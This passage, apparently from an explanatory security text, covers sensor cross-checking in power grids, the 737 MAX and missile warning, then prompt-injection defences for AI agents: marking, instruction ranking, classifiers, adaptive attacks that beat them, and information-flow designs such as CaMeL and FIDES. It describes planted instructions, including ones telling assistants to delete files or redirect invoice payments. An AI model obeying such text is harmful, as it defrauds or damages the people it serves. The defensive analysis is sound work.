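An attacker may need to control only a few meters to do this. In the longer journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) ran simulations on standard test grids. In the largest, which had 300 buses (the points where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to control only 10 meters to insert a chosen error into one state variable. Most meter readings depend only on nearby conditions, so the attacker only has to change readings near the false value. The attacker can also add a little extra error, since the threshold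 allows for ordinary measurement noise.

The attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker must know H, which depends on which lines and equipment are in service and changes often with maintenance and outages. He must also alter several meters, many of them inside guarded substations, or their data on the way to the control centre. The linear model is only an approximation, especially for large grids, so a falsification calculated from it may have less effect on a real grid. Liu and colleagues also note that experienced operators might notice something odd. There would be no such check if an automatic controller acted on the estimate without an operator.

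### Protecting some of the measurements

The algebra also shows why it helps to secure some of the meters, for example with better locks and authenticated links. The attacker must then find a nonzero change c that leaves every protected reading unchanged. If the protected readings are enough to determine the whole state, no such change exists, and every attack of this kind fails.

In the three-sensor example, protecting one sensor is enough to reveal the attack. The attacker can raise the other two readings to 15, but the protected one stays at 10 and the residual becomes large. The operators must then trust the protected sensor over the other two, because the usual procedure of removing the reading with the largest residual would discard the only correct one.

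A grid needs many more protected meters. Liu and colleagues prove that in a grid with m meters and n voltage angles to estimate, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an undetectable falsification, so a defender must protect at least n. The 300-bus grid has about one voltage angle to estimate per bus, so a defender must protect roughly 300 of its 1,122 meters. The choice of meters also matters, since 300 in one region would leave the state elsewhere undetermined. This is much cheaper than protecting every meter, but the protection must hold at every chosen site.

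### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on one sensor. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall, the aircraft's larger engines made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing added this system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, each a small vane on the side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time.

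Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that in each accident a false reading from a single vane had activated MCAS. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If the pilots corrected it with the trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. Repeated activations moved the stabilizer so far that the pilots could not compensate with the control column alone.

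A repair shop had miscalibrated the vane on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody caught the error. The computer that reads the vane checks its electrical circuit and labels the data "valid" if the circuit works. A miscalibrated or bent vane has a working circuit, so the computer labels its wrong angle "valid" too. The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous".

In the redesign, the flight control computers compare the two vanes' readings and use them only if they differ by 5.5 degrees or less. If a larger difference lasts for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A smaller threshold would switch MCAS off unnecessarily, and a larger one would let it act on worse data.

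Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. This is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft rarely needs it and can fly safely with it off. A function that had to keep working after a sensor fault would need a third sensor to identify the faulty one.

When the two readings are close enough, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous output. If one vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the other swings between 1 and 7, the output stays at 4. The output always lies between the two current readings, so if one vane is correct, the error is no more than 5.5 degrees, except when the readings briefly differ by more. The method cannot identify which vane is correct, because the previous output is not a reading from a third sensor.

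If the computer detects a broken circuit in one vane, MCAS skips the comparison and continues with the other vane alone. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Even if one happened, MCAS could now make only a single movement of at most 2.5 degrees. Boeing also limited the total movement so that the pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the control column, even if the sensor checks fail.

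Boeing had designed a cockpit warning for when the vanes disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The warning now works on all the aircraft and appears when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The FAA made both the new flight control software and the warning mandatory, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

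### False warnings of nuclear attack

The US missile warning system of the 1970s and 1980s used two different physical signs to detect an attack. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars could detect the missile itself several minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, calls this "dual phenomenology" and describes it as a fundamental feature of the system. A false sign of a launch in the infrared data, such as a hot spot on the ground, is unlikely to also produce a radar track of a missile heading for North America.

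The satellites had to be very sensitive, so they produced many detections that someone had to evaluate. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. The next stage, a threat assessment conference, brings in senior officers, and they reached it only four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. One concerned a falling rocket body that a radar mistook for a missile, and another concerned a real Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path. The other two came from faults in the warning system's own computers.

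On 9 November 1979, the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) indicated a mass attack. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, someone had accidentally fed test data into the live system. Press reports said a staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls that account a distortion because the false warning came from software simulating a Soviet attack. NORAD later built a separate test centre for $16 million.

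At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, in case they needed to escape an attack. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command post received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

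Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the staff concluded within minutes that the data was false. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The cause was a faulty chip in a communications device at NORAD. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

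According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, the same device had caused a six-second false warning on 28 May. After the June alarm, NORAD changed a program to recognise the error if it recurred. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, false warnings again reached SAC and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews again started their engines. The changed program did not immediately identify the error.

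All the false data on 3 June arrived through NORAD. SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so they could see that the sensors had detected nothing. This independent check was weaker for land-based missiles, because the radars that would confirm such an attack reported only to NORAD. After the June alarms, SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. NORAD added checks on its outgoing messages and a display of what it was sending, and it changed its test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning.

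Official views of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly. GAO said the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both claims can be true, because starting bomber engines is far short of an attack but could alarm an opponent who noticed. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter after the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

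Confirmation by a second sensor also takes time. A land-based missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and a submarine-launched missile could arrive sooner. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. An attacker who can cause false alarms first could also exploit a cross-check that makes operators discount a warning.

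### Common causes

Redundancy is most effective when failures are independent. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on one flight in a million. But if 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together on about one flight in 20,000, 50 times as often. A third sensor with the same weakness hardly helps. Three independent sensors would all fail on one flight in a billion, but the shared cause would still disable all three on one flight in 20,000.

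Attackers make correlated failures more likely because they look for flaws that the sensors share. The median of five readings tolerates two bad ones, but if all five sensors run the same software, a flaw that lets an attacker control one probably lets him control them all. The number of bad sensors is then likely to be zero or five. Designers who assume that at most f sensors are bad are therefore assuming that the sensors differ enough not to fail together, and buying more of the same model doesn't support that assumption.

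A shared supplier or repair shop can introduce the same error into every sensor. If a shop miscalibrated both angle-of-attack vanes of a 737 MAX by 8 degrees in the same direction, their readings would agree, and comparing them in flight would not reveal the error. Checking each vane against a known angle would. Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required operators to hold each vane at set positions with a fixture and confirm its reading. A final independent check was also added to the sensor's repair manual.

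Shared data is harder to spot. The redesigned 737 MAX has two flight control computers that calculate stabilizer commands and check each other. To make their results comparable, the standby computer uses the same sensor data as the active one. Comparing the results is a good way to catch a faulty processor, but if the data is wrong, both computers will calculate the same wrong command.

Faults in wiring and power can also defeat redundancy. The FAA's review found that two sets of wires controlling the 737 MAX's stabilizer ran too close together, so one short circuit could affect both. Boeing rerouted them. GAO (1985) found that the missile warning system had gained redundant equipment since its false alarms, but its central command centre had not yet received an uninterruptible power supply. A power failure could therefore have disabled the main computers and their backups together.

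Sensors based on different physics share fewer weaknesses. Two satellite navigation receivers on one ship will both accept the same delayed signals, but a gyroscope and a speed log, which measures the ship's movement through the water, do not use those signals. Positions estimated from these two instruments are less accurate, and their errors grow over time, so comparing them with the satellite position requires a wide threshold. An attacker could gradually move the ship's apparent position without exceeding it.

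The same test of independence applies to the invoice agent. Comparing a payment with the supplier's record will not reveal the fraud if a thief has already changed the record. Phoning the supplier is a better check, as long as the agent takes the number from a record older than the thief's email, because a number in the email's signature block may belong to the thief.

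## Filtering malicious instructions out of what a language model reads

Checking an invoice against other records can reveal a wrong amount or account number, but it can't stop prompt injection, because a planted sentence telling the agent to ignore its instructions contains no factual claim to check. Developers have three main defences against such text: marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, training the model to rank instructions by source, and running classifiers that scan text before the model reads it. These defences make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, so their value depends on how often they fail and how many times an attacker can try.

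### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence changes how an email appears in the prompt without removing any of its words. The software that assembles the prompt puts a marker before and after the email and adds an instruction to treat everything between the markers as data. A stronger version also puts a special character between the words of the email, so that no part of it looks like the company's own instructions. Microsoft uses a method of this kind, called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

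Marking is easy to add to any model because it doesn't require retraining. If the software picks new random markers for each email, an attacker can't guess them and end the marked passage early. But the model still reads the whole email, and the markers only shift its predictions about what text should come next. David C recommends marking to make injection harder.

### Training models to rank instructions

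Developers can also train the model to give some sources priority over others. The developer's instructions usually rank first and the user's second, while text from emails, web pages and tools ranks last and should carry no authority. The developer creates practice tasks in which a low-ranking source contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. Training then adjusts the model's weights to favour answers that complete the request and ignore the planted instruction. The trained model receives a prompt with each part labelled by source, and it produces an ordinary answer or action. It raises no separate alarm, so if it follows a planted instruction, the log may show only a normal-looking action, such as a payment.

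The model learns from the attacks in its practice tasks, and even a large collection of attacks may contain little variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks where they knew the original model was weak. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. This is a small test, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they ran. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, because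 a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in different words.

The PIPETTE system rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

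Ranking instructions is also a poor way to judge ordinary business requests. Almost every invoice contains a request, such as to pay within 30 days, and the agent is there to act on some of these. A thief can write "we have changed banks, and our new account is below" without trying to override anyone's instructions. If the company has told the agent to keep supplier records up to date, a model that ranks instructions perfectly may still save the thief's account number.

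### Scanning text with classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that reads the email first and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the software discards the email or holds it for a person. Developers train classifiers on harmless text and known attacks. A company can add a classifier to a language model it cannot retrain, and each alarm leaves a record.

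Classifiers miss attacks that read like routine office text, and lowering the threshold to catch them also flags more harmless email. When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged emails are harmless. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of which contain an injection. If its classifier catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, it will flag nine attacks and about 100 harmless emails, so about one flagged email in twelve contains an injection. After a few months of this, staff may start releasing flagged emails without reading them.

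Blocking can also keep an agent from finishing its task when the alarm is correct. In one test in the PIPETTE study, a classifier called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks because PromptGuard threw out the documents the agent needed along with the planted text. For the invoice agent, holding a flagged email for a person to review is therefore better than deleting it, since a real supplier may be waiting for the money.

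### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers of these defences often report that almost no attacks get through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests behind such claims are too easy. Most of them replay a fixed list of known attacks or run general-purpose attack software with little computing power. A real attacker can study a defence and revise the malicious text until it gets through.

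The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences. Three change the prompt, three train the model, and four are classifiers. The other two rely on something the attacker is unlikely to know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text.

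For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated attackers repeatedly propose a text, try it on the defended model, score the result, and use the score to improve the next proposal. The researchers assumed the attacker has plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat defences by hand.

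| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% of the cases tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
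| MELON | Runs the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Several of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The researchers also beat Data Sentinel, the second defence that relies on a secret, in every case. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Attacks on those two succeeded at least 96% of the time.

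On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every case. Stacking several classifiers did not solve the problem either.

These figures show that a determined attacker can beat the defences, but not how much time or money he would need. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all in the same way. The automated attacker could see each classifier's confidence score, which a thief emailing a company could not. But the thief may not need the score, because anyone can download some of these classifiers, practise on a private copy, and send the company only the text that worked. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

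### Success rates in 2026

AI companies now publish injection success rates in their system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Many of these figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that collects attacks from public competitions. Each rate below is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Who reported the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
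|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Anthropic figures from the company's July system card for Opus 5. On a single attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figures for Astra and a second figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from a set of 1,810 attacks. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by more than many of the models differ from each other, so small differences between figures from separate reports mean little.

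Google's figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's two models did best, with Anthropic's close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron did worst, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally weaker. A company that runs its own model to keep its invoices private may therefore be choosing one that attackers can redirect almost at will.

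The success of an attack also depends on where the model works. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, and extra safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%. Safeguards helped more in a coding test of Opus 4.8, where VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%.

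Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. That is too few to show that prompt injection is solved for browser agents, though The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests it may be. If attacks would work in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successful attacks about 5% of the time, and attackers don't pick scenarios at random.

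### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. Sending 100 emails costs a thief almost nothing, so a 1% success rate is less safe than it sounds.

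In practice the risk often grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in two scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 98, the average success rate stays at 2% no matter how many times the attacker tries.

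That is only partly reassuring, because a company whose agent is in one of the two weak scenarios has no protection at all, and a thief can find such a company by sending the same email to thousands of companies. Companies that use the same model share its weaknesses, as sensors from one manufacturer do. A skilled attacker also learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The formula leaves this out, and so does a test with a fixed set of attacks.

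### Injections on public web pages

Most injections on the public web are still crude. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that adds 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google looked for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, SecurityWeek reports. Google found that many of the matches were false positives from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The same problem arises when a classifier screens a company's mail and someone forwards a security newsletter.

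Most of the real injections Google found seemed to be experiments or pranks by site owners. Some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these simple attacks were unlikely to work. Malicious injections grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to passages from the study in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

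That growth figure doesn't measure how likely an agent is to encounter an attack, because a very small number that rises by 32% is still small. A search for known patterns also misses most new ones. Google excluded social media, leaving it for a separate study, and an archive of web pages contains no private email, where a thief would attack the invoice agent. The study is better evidence of what a browsing agent encounters by chance than of what a company with money to steal should expect.

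### Lower rates without a guarantee

In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection, because he expects some risk to remain. He says a system that cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

AI companies report steady improvement. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker improved through self-play. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents this as a way for safety to keep pace with the models' abilities. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in both training and testing, so Gray Swan's result of 8.5% within 15 attempts is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks. Even at 99.79%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding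 at least once in about 330 tries, assuming the attempts are independent.

The two views are compatible. The companies have shown that attack success rates can fall quickly, while David C claims that no rate achieved this way is a guarantee. OpenAI itself said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). A low rate may be enough for an agent that summarises newsletters, but an agent that can send €12,400 to a stranger needs a limit that holds even when an injection succeeds.

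### Filters in front of another gate

A filter can occasionally fail without immediately causing a loss if there is a second check after it. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of attacks, and a check of the account number, written in ordinary code, lets through 2%. If the two fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that gets past the code check also gets past the filter, 2% get through, and the filter stops nothing that the code check would have missed. For example, a polite email announcing a new bank account could pass both checks if a thief has already changed the supplier's record to match. The second check should therefore work differently from the filter, so a second language model reading the same email is a poor choice.

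Filters also reduce the number of attacks that the other gates have to handle, which matters most if one of them is a person with limited attention. They can also give early warning of attacks. David C expects that attackers will usually need to refine their attacks, so he advises companies to log what goes into and out of the model and to investigate failed tool calls. If the invoice agent's filter blocks five emails about the same supplier in a week, the company can suspend payments to that supplier and phone it before a sixth gets through.

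## Keeping untrusted data from steering actions

A thief's email may redirect a language model however well its developer trained it. Information-flow control is designed on the assumption that this will happen, and it limits the damage. Ordinary software puts an integrity label on every piece of data, copies the label to everything derived from that data, and refuses a payment if untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The software doesn't need to recognise the attack, so rewording the email doesn't help the thief.

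### Integrity levels and certified procedures

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of the US research organisation MITRE, proposed ranking a computer's programs and data by integrity and preventing information from flowing upwards. Under his strict rule, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or change data more trustworthy than itself. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the same principle to agents: low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

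Biba also described a more lenient version in which a program may read anything, but its rank drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. A payment program that opens a stranger's email can keep running but can no longer make payments.

Either version would stop most businesses from operating if they applied it without exceptions, because orders, invoices and payments usually begin with something an outsider sent. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson addressed this by separating data whose integrity the system protects, such as a ledger, from unprotected data, such as typed input. Only certified procedures, which a responsible person has examined and found to keep the records valid, may change protected data. A certified procedure that takes unprotected input must either turn that input into a valid entry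 or reject it. Clark and Wilson also wanted different people to carry out different steps, so that the person who orders goods cannot also approve the payment for them.

Accounts departments worked this way long before computers. A clerk compares an invoice with the purchase order and delivery note before entering it in the ledger, and that comparison is the certified procedure. Much recent research on agents is about finding a procedure that does the same job when a language model reads the invoice.

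### Labels on data and on decisions

The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Data derived from several inputs is trusted only if all of them were. With ⊔ as the sign for combining labels,

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, and U ⊔ U = U.

If the invoice agent writes a note based on the company's purchase order and a supplier's email, the note is untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed integrity label, which lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. If Ann and Ben can edit one document, and Ben and Carla can edit another, then anything derived from both has all three names on its label. Confidentiality labels list the people who may read the data, and anything derived from several sources may be read only by people who may read all of them. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and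 Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read something derived from both. Such a label could stop the agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another.

In an ordinary program, software can trace a value through the code to find which inputs affected it. A language model mixes everything in its prompt, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes separating the influence of each input as an open research problem. It is therefore safest to assume that every word in the prompt affected the output. If the prompt contains one untrusted email, everything the model produces should be treated as untrusted, including its choice of what to do next. Some researchers try to loosen this restriction by finding the inputs that mattered and running the model again on those alone, which can justify a more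 trusted label for the new output.

The software checks these labels each time the model proposes a tool call. Let ℓ₀ be the label of the prompt from which the model chose the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of the call's arguments, such as an account number and an amount. A strict policy allows a consequential call only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

A more practical policy requires only that the decision to act and the arguments that matter be trusted. When an agent sends a message, for example, the recipient must be trusted but the text need not be. For a payment, the account and amount must be trusted, while the reference line on the bank statement could come from the supplier's email.

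An ordinary agent becomes much less useful under such a policy. If the invoice agent starts by reading the email, the software treats its prompt as untrusted and blocks every later payment. Costa and colleagues measured this effect using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. An ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them.

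### A planner that never reads the email

The agent can keep its ability to pay if the model that chooses its actions never sees the email. Willison suggested in 2023 that developers split the work between two models, and Debenedetti and colleagues built on the idea in a 2025 system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the original system's parts. A planner model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in the program's variables, but has no tools and cannot give the planner instructions.

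Suppose the finance manager types "Pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice". The planner might write a program with these steps:

1. Find the latest invoice email from the packaging supplier and store it as `email`.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the purchase order number in `email` and store it as `order`.
3. Look up `order` in the purchasing system and store the price as `amount`.
4. Look up the supplier's record and store the bank account as `account`.
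5. Pay `amount` to `account`.

The planner finishes writing this program before any model reads the email. If the email contains an instruction to pay €50,000 to account 881, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong value for `order`. The program takes the account from the supplier's record, so an attacker cannot redirect the money.

Even with separate models, an attacker can redirect a payment if the program takes its account number from the email. He can print his own account number on the invoice instead of planting an instruction. Girrens and Wang point out that an agent can then pay him while following the user's intended steps exactly. CaMeL guards against this by recording where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that can refuse a payment if the account number came from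 an email.

The strict label rule would block even the five-step program, because the order number came from the email and the amount found with it is therefore also untrusted. A thief could use a false number to choose which order the company pays. A policy written for the payment tool could allow the amount if the order belongs to this supplier and is still unpaid. Such a policy would be a certified procedure in Clark and Wilson's sense, but it would have to be correct. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's guarantees depend on the quality of each such policy.

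### Hiding only the untrusted parts

In FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, the planner chooses one step at a time instead of having to write the whole program in advance. It sees the result of each step, except for any data that would make its prompt untrusted. The software stores that data in variables and shows the planner only their names. For example, the planner might see an email's date and authenticated sender, with a name such as `email_1.body` in place of the text. It can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model process it, or open it. Opening it makes the prompt untrusted and restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

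Many office tasks don't require the planner to read the contents of any variable. To forward three emails to a colleague, it passes the variables that hold them to the messaging tool. To send a summary instead, it has the quarantined model write one to a new variable and passes that variable to the tool. In both cases, the planner chooses the tool and the recipient from the user's request alone. An attacker can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the summary to be empty.

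Researchers tested FIDES with the most effective of AgentDojo's standard attacks. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successes against either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after reading the logs.

The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every field the attacks used. A company labelling its own mail has no list of future attacks, and an attacker needs only one field that the company has wrongly marked as trusted.

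With the policy checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and about 16 points more when both used o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. But the checks still greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. In banking, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 52.5% of tasks, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary agent with no checks.

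### Tasks that depend on what the email contains

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same series of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contained. In a data-dependent task, the planner needs information from the data before it can choose the next step. Data-dependent tasks make up only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but about 44% of its banking tasks, where the design is hardest to use.

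Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payments, as its policy requires, because files with legitimate instructions have the same label as files with planted ones. CaMeL has similar trouble with tasks whose plans must change along the way. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at a comparable level of task performance. But *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentDyn, a later benchmark of changing tasks, on which the tested versions of CaMeL completed no tasks.

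One compromise is to let the planner see a very short answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no query about whether there is a request, and reads only the answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. FIDES can include the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

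A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction, but an attacker may still control it. If the question is whether an email contains an invoice for an open order, a false yes might make the company pay a real supplier too early. A false yes about whether a supplier has changed banks could start a fraud. Ten yes-or-no answers together can also distinguish 1,024 cases, enough to pick out one supplier from a thousand. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, takes the stricter approach of treating every step that depends on an untrusted answer as untrusted.

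### Endorsing data and approving actions

When the planner has to open an untrusted email, a person can help by approving one proposed action. A person entitled to do so can also endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means deciding to treat it as trusted.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each needing a consequential tool call. If no one endorses the email before the agent opens it, a person has to approve all ten calls. If a person endorses it first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent can do all ten tasks without asking again.

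The single decision is harder to get right because someone who endorses an email has to judge all of its text before knowing what the agent will do with it, whereas someone who approves a payment sees a particular account and amount. An eleventh task hidden in white letters would go through with the other ten. I would let a finance clerk endorse a colleague's list of bills to pay, but have the clerk approve payments one by one if they depend on a supplier's email.

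Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that chooses between these options. It runs on top of FIDES, but its planner also has the labels and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. If none of those calls is consequential, it can open the variable without asking anyone.

In one example, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent found two emails about the password, one from the service's own domain and one from a similar-sounding AOL address. It opened the first and gave the user the link without needing a person's permission. The policy treats replies to the user as harmless, so it would also have let the agent pass on a link from the AOL address. The labels would not have protected a user who clicked a false link and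 typed in a password.

### Measuring how often an agent needs a person

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests made secure agents look worse than they are. Those tests failed a secure agent whenever its policy blocked a necessary action, but let the ordinary agent act freely. In practice, many ordinary agents must ask a person for approval before each consequential action, so the researchers propose counting these requests.

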